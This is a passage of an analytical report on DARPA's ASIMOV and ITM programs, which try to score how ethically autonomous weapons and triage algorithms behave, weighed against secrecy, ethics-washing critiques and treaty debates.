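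DARPA also doesn't appear to have published any of the replies to its 2023 request for information, or a summary of them. It wrote in the request that it would disclose submissions "only for review and evaluation", and that it had no obligation to acknowledge them or respond. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put its two replies on its own website. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many experts replied, whether any opposed military AI altogether, or which ideas the agency took up. DARPA asked for unclassified papers, so national security is a poor reason to withhold all of them, although some may contain proprietary material.

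Congress could ask DARPA for more information, but in 2015 it repealed a requirement for the agency to submit a strategic plan every two years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The plan covered DARPA's goals, programs and management policies. Although it wasn't an ethics report, it gave legislators a regular occasion to ask about ethical issues.

### Secrecy and permission to publish

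Some of this secrecy has good reasons. People are more likely to admit a weakness in a predecisional program if their words won't appear in public. Early disclosure could also give one bidder an advantage. But much of an adviser's work is on programs they can't discuss publicly. Six months into the job, Crootof said she had spent the vast majority of her time on programs she couldn't yet discuss.

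However, this reason weakens once DARPA announces a program, because the design is then public. The agency could release a summary of the assessment with sensitive parts removed. Freedom-of-information law often allows agencies to withhold internal advice even after a decision, but it doesn't require them to. DARPA and its advisers don't appear to have publicly explained why assessments of announced programs remain private.

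DARPA's reply on openness is about research results. DARPA says its awards for fundamental research come with no publication restrictions, export controls or citizenship requirements. It does restrict work that could reveal how military systems perform, or manufacturing technologies critical to defense.

ASIMOV didn't start under the more open policy. In the solicitation, DARPA expected the work not to count as fundamental research, and expected performers to need its permission before publishing any information or results. Bidders could argue that their part was fundamental, but the government alone would decide. The program also had a guide to handling "controlled unclassified information", material that isn't secret but that the government still restricts.

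Eleven months later, when DARPA announced the awards, it said that ASIMOV's work would be public and that it intended the eventual tools to be open to the world for testing and use. This is compatible with requiring permission to publish, since DARPA can give permission whenever it likes. But if the contracts followed the solicitation, DARPA decides which results outsiders see, and a contractor would need its consent to publish a finding that the whole approach didn't work.

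Some work is being published. *REBAR*, a DARPA-funded paper from May 2026, proposes a "Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness" and almost certainly comes from ASIMOV, given its subject and funding. It carries a notice that the views are not DARPA's. The agency also planned a Technical Community Panel, drawn from open-source developers, which would receive interim versions of the benchmarks at least twice a year for independent testing. The panel could be a better check than the ELSI group because its members can run the software and find faults. But DARPA expected a large part of the government's own evaluation team to join, which would make the panel less independent.

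Outsiders can scrutinize DARPA's research when they have enough information, as they did with Insect Allies, a biology program that aimed to protect crops by using insects to carry gene-altering viruses to plants. In 2018 a group of scientists and lawyers argued in the journal *Science* that others might see the program as an effort to develop a biological weapon, and that a simplified version could threaten almost any crop. DARPA replied that it was funding tests only in secure greenhouses and had involved regulators from the start. The critics didn't accept that the program's relative openness made it any safer, but that openness allowed them to examine the work plan and make a specific objection, which DARPA then had to answer in public.

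## Does measuring machine ethics restrain autonomous weapons or help to justify them?

ASIMOV aims to develop a way to score how ethically an autonomous weapon behaves. Scoring could keep dangerous weapons off the battlefield, but a high score could also reassure people about a weapon they would otherwise have opposed. Some critics expect ethics work of this kind mostly to provide that reassurance.

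### How ASIMOV would score a weapon

In its January 2024 solicitation for ASIMOV, DARPA asked bidders to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act well in it. DARPA modeled this on the Technology Readiness Level, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. ASIMOV would give a weapon a separate level for each of the Pentagon's five AI principles, so it might reach level 8 for "equitable" but only level 5 for "responsible".

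The standard of good behavior is "military operational values", which DARPA defines as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel during operations. In practice, these values include doctrine, the laws of war, rules of engagement, the commander's intent and any ethical standards that someone can list. They are narrower than ethics in the ordinary sense, and DARPA wanted the program's ELSI group to contribute thinking from outside them.

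Contractors break each principle down into "observables" that a computer can log, such as whether the weapon complied with a no-strike list, estimated the harm to civilians, or could break off an attack. They also need "test ports", which let testers read the software's intermediate reasoning. Without these, a weapon could hold its fire for a bad reason and still pass the test.

A simulator then generates increasingly difficult scenarios. The first might only require the weapon to recognize a certain kind of combatant. Later ones add more forces, weaker communications, changes in the rules of engagement or an enemy who uses deception. In the second phase, DARPA wanted even harder cases, such as treacherous tactics that abuse the laws of war and orders that create a dilemma under those laws.

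DARPA set three measures for judging the benchmarks. Coverage is the share of scenarios that a benchmark can score accurately, with targets of 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. Repeatability is how often it returns the correct level when testers change small details, with targets of 68% and then 95%. Compactness is higher when a benchmark needs fewer inputs, and DARPA had not yet set a target for it.

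These are sensible engineering goals, but meeting them can't show that the "correct" level is ethically correct, because somebody has to decide beforehand which level is right. A benchmark could tolerate far too many civilian deaths and still be perfectly repeatable.

### A worked example

*REBAR*, the DARPA-funded paper from May 2026, contains the clearest public example of such a score. Several of its contributors work at Kitware, which has a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract. The tests run on a simulator from Duality AI, which also works with Kitware on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025).

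Suppose a drone has to find an enemy vehicle. Testers rate each condition that makes the task harder on a scale up to 100. In one of *REBAR*'s examples, the rain rates 20, the fog 30, the drone's altitude just over 50 and the position of the sun over 60. The whole scenario gets the lowest rating, 20, as a precaution, because success in light rain doesn't show that the drone can cope with heavy rain. If the drone recognizes the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames where the vehicle is in view, it earns roughly 20 points. If it doesn't, it earns no score, and the failure lowers its "confidence", the share of behaviors it got right.

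The next step combines several behaviors. The difficulty ratings and results below come from *REBAR*'s scoring example, but the behaviors are invented here to make the example easier to follow.

| Behavior | Difficulty | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps clear of bystanders | 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Recognizes the vehicle | 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Stays out of a forbidden zone | 50 | Pass | Pass |
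| **Score** | | 30 | 50 |
| **Confidence** | | 100% | 67% |

The score is the lowest difficulty among the behaviors that the drone *passed*. The second run therefore gets the higher score, even though the drone failed the bystander test. Over both runs, the drone averages a score of 40 with 83% confidence.

*REBAR* uses this method so that readers can see difficulty and reliability separately, and it works if they look at both numbers. But an official who looked only at the score would prefer a drone that always failed the bystander test to one that always passed it. That's a serious flaw in a readiness level, because much of its appeal is that people can quote it as a single number.

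The term "ethical difficulty" is also doubtful here, because fog makes a vehicle harder to see but doesn't create a moral dilemma. DARPA had asked for a test of how weapons reason about ethical choices rather than how well they recognize objects. The team came closer to this in its main experiment, which varied the number of civilians and how near they were.

In that experiment, the team ran a simple simulated drone through 215 scenario configurations. It classified objects well and usually accomplished its mission, but it did badly at holding back from marking targets near civilians, even in easy scenarios. The team concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be. A test of mission success alone would have missed this problem. The experiment is the best evidence so far that such scores can be useful, although the team had written the drone's software itself as a demonstration,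 so no contract depended on the result.

### Who sets the weights?

Testers also have to decide how much weight to give each value. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) tried to calculate these weights automatically in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. All three work at the University of New South Wales, which has an ASIMOV contract. The paper was partly funded by the Pentagon, but doesn't mention ASIMOV.

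In their invented example, a weapon operates in two kinds of scenario. The first averages 15 points for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain). The second averages 8 and 10. With equal weights, the first scenario appears better for using the weapon, scoring 9.5 to the second's 9. Another method, which draws on a human expert's expectations, puts 93% of the weight on proportionality, and the second scenario then scores 9.86 to the first's 4.77. Changing the weights reverses the advice about where to use the weapon, even though its behavior is the same.

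Akay and colleagues take this as a reason to include human judgment. But even in the second method, the expert isn't asked how much proportionality matters. The method gives more weight to whatever departs furthest from what the expert expected.

They propose giving less weight to a value that hardly varies across scenarios. They accept that casualties should therefore get less weight if they were high in every scenario. That is reasonable for choosing between equally deadly options, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to use any of them.

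### Funding and status

DARPA requested $5 million for ASIMOV for 2024 and $22 million for 2025, but the program's funding is harder to trace after that. For 2026, HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, a summary of the agency's request, lists work on ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems under the Advanced Systems project. DARPA requested $445.3 million for the whole project, according to Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). Neither source gives a separate figure for ASIMOV.

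DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each, with the second optional. It announced the contracts in December 2024, so a full program would finish around the end of 2026. DARPA has posted no results on its program page, *ASIMOV*, and doesn't say there whether the second phase went ahead. Apart from *REBAR*, there is little public work by which to judge the program.

### Matching a machine to a medic

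ITM uses a person as its standard rather than a set of principles. Its researchers measure how someone makes hard decisions, align an algorithm with that person's priorities, and test whether people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm that decides as they would.

British and American researchers tried this with military medics in October 2025, at Colchester and Brize Norton in England. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the British government's account from March 2026, describes triage cases with no correct answer. The medics had to decide whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first, how much a patient's likely length and quality of life should count, and whether to favor someone from a similar military background over another person with comparable injuries.

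The researchers first recorded each participant's priorities, using desktop exercises and then virtual reality. They then showed the participants decisions by a "medic" whose priorities either matched theirs or didn't, and asked whether they would trust this medic enough to delegate to it. Participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The account includes no numerical results.

Even a strong result would show that people trust the algorithm, not that its decisions are ethical. A medic who favors their own side may well prefer an algorithm that does the same. People may also trust a decision-maker less once they know it's a machine. When DARPA announced ITM in 2022, ethicists asked whose values it would use. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, asked in The Washington Post whether badly hurt civilians would get lower priority.

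### Is ethics something you can measure?

Asaro has a more basic objection to ASIMOV, which is that ethics "isn't quantitative". Software can practice a task billions of times, he told The New Republic, but people grow in moral character over a lifetime by making some poor decisions and learning from them.

He may be right that no machine can develop a moral character this way. But ASIMOV measures conduct, and testers can count how often a drone marks a target beside a civilian without deciding whether the drone has a conscience. His argument is stronger for situations that no tester foresaw, where people must rely on character because no rule fits. It also matters for obedience, since good people sometimes refuse orders, while following the commander's intent is a central value in ASIMOV. DARPA's plan to test weapons on orders that create legal dilemmas would cover only the part of this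 problem that the law recognizes.

Crootof replied that she wasn't claiming DARPA thinks a computer can capture ethics. She saw value in settling the matter "more definitively", whatever the answer. In DARPA's announcement of the contracts, ASIMOV's program manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted that the agency didn't know if the task was "even possible".

This is a good answer as long as the program could show that ethics can't be measured, but it's unclear how it would. Failed benchmarks could mean that ethics can't be measured, or that the contractors did a poor job. If the benchmarks met every target, they would be thorough and consistent, but Asaro could still deny that they measured ethics.

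### From advice to legitimacy

The ethics-washing charge doesn't depend on whether the measurements are any good. Applied to ASIMOV, it goes like this:

1. DARPA asks how to tell whether an autonomous weapon behaves ethically.
2. The question assumes that somebody will build the weapon. Advisers can suggest improvements, but they have no veto.
3. The work produces something to point to, such as an advisory panel or a score.
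4. When people object to the weapon, officials and manufacturers point to it. Opposition weakens, although nobody has answered the objection.

The first three steps describe ASIMOV fairly well. DARPA usually replies that the program isn't building weapons, autonomous systems or algorithms for them. That's true of what the program funds, but critics charge that it helps make other people's weapons acceptable. Weapons could also use the methods developed to test them. Akay and colleagues write that an autonomous system could itself use their weighting method to decide whether to fire at a target.

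Some of the best evidence for the fourth step comes from DARPA's solicitation. DARPA observed that technical standards often have to exist before a technology spreads, as with Bluetooth and wifi, and argued that standards would be "critical to wider acceptance" of autonomy. So wider acceptance was one of the program's stated aims. This doesn't prove bad faith, because people might accept the weapons because testing had made them safer. There is also no known case of an official using an ASIMOV score to defend a weapon.

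Lucy Suchman's "ethics-washing" remark was about the Pentagon's five principles, but it also bears on ASIMOV, whose scores start from those principles. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) pointed out that they place no restrictions on how the military may use AI. Mark Esper, then defense secretary, said the principles would speed up the adoption of lawful and ethical uses. Although a benchmark can make the principles more precise, it can't add prohibitions they lack.

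The political theorist Elke Schwarz criticizes "responsible AI" more broadly in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, a September 2026 essay about military AI in general. She thinks that turning responsibility into design requirements is important work, but that it mostly amounts to complying with the law, and what is lawful isn't always ethical. For Schwarz, responsibility is a relationship in which people answer to those their actions affect, and treat them as humans and not as data points. She fears that a phrase as elastic as "responsible AI" will hollow out ethical thought. She would instead ask whether what we are doing now will lead to a more violent future.

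Schwarz's question concerns the combined effect of many weapons and many governments' decisions, so no readiness level addresses it. But an army deciding whether to use a particular drone next month also needs to know how the drone behaves around civilians, and answering Schwarz's question wouldn't provide that information.

### A treaty or a test

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch want a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or work without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. They are concerned about errors and who would answer for them. They also object on grounds of dignity, because they think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even when it picks a lawful target. Better scores on ethics tests help address the concerns about errors and accountability, but not the objection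 about dignity.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single country can block them. The convention's expert group was asked to draft elements of a possible agreement, without settling whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general had called for a treaty by 2026, but the talks hadn't produced one by late that year.

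The lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons is a problem for both treaties and tests. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted standard for deciding whether something is a fully autonomous weapon, and that most researchers regard autonomy as a matter of degree. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a ban or a compulsory test by describing its product as semi-autonomous.

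The strongest case for ASIMOV is that regulators need something to measure. DARPA compares this to the US electrical code, whose written rules for safe wiring allow an inspector to fail a building. The treaty that campaigners want would leave some autonomous weapons legal, and governments would need a way to check those. Shared tests would also help outsiders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for language models in a simulated military crisis, notes that few such tests of military decision-making exist.

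Measurement might save civilians' lives, too. One applicant to ASIMOV told The New Republic that, in theory, an AI could follow the laws of war far better than people do. A machine needn't act out of fear, anger or exhaustion, as soldiers do. But the total harm also depends on how often armies use the weapons. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians per strike, but its good record led an army to strike three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

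### What would count as restraint

The clearest evidence of restraint would be a weapon that the Pentagon rejected, redesigned or kept away from civilians because of a poor score. That evidence would be stronger if officials had set the pass mark beforehand and the decision had cost them money or delayed the weapon. Publishing bad results about real weapons would also suggest restraint. Lowering the pass mark after a failure, or citing a good score as a reason to oppose a treaty, would suggest that officials were using the scores to justify weapons. None of this has happened in public, and *REBAR*'s warning about its own demonstration drone is the nearest thing to a rejection.

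No one is required to use the scores. DARPA wrote in the solicitation that it wasn't trying to create a formal standard, and left that to later Pentagon programs. A score would fit most naturally into the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for many autonomous weapons, but the department is rewriting that directive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that policy in this area "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief. He also said that policy has to account for the different risks that different autonomous systems carry. The department could choose to use ethics scores to help sort systems by risk.

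The Pentagon is preparing to use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October 2026, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2 December 2026). Congress may also set limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the 2027 defense bill. If a law required weapons to pass an ethics test before use, the scores would have an authority that DARPA can't give them.
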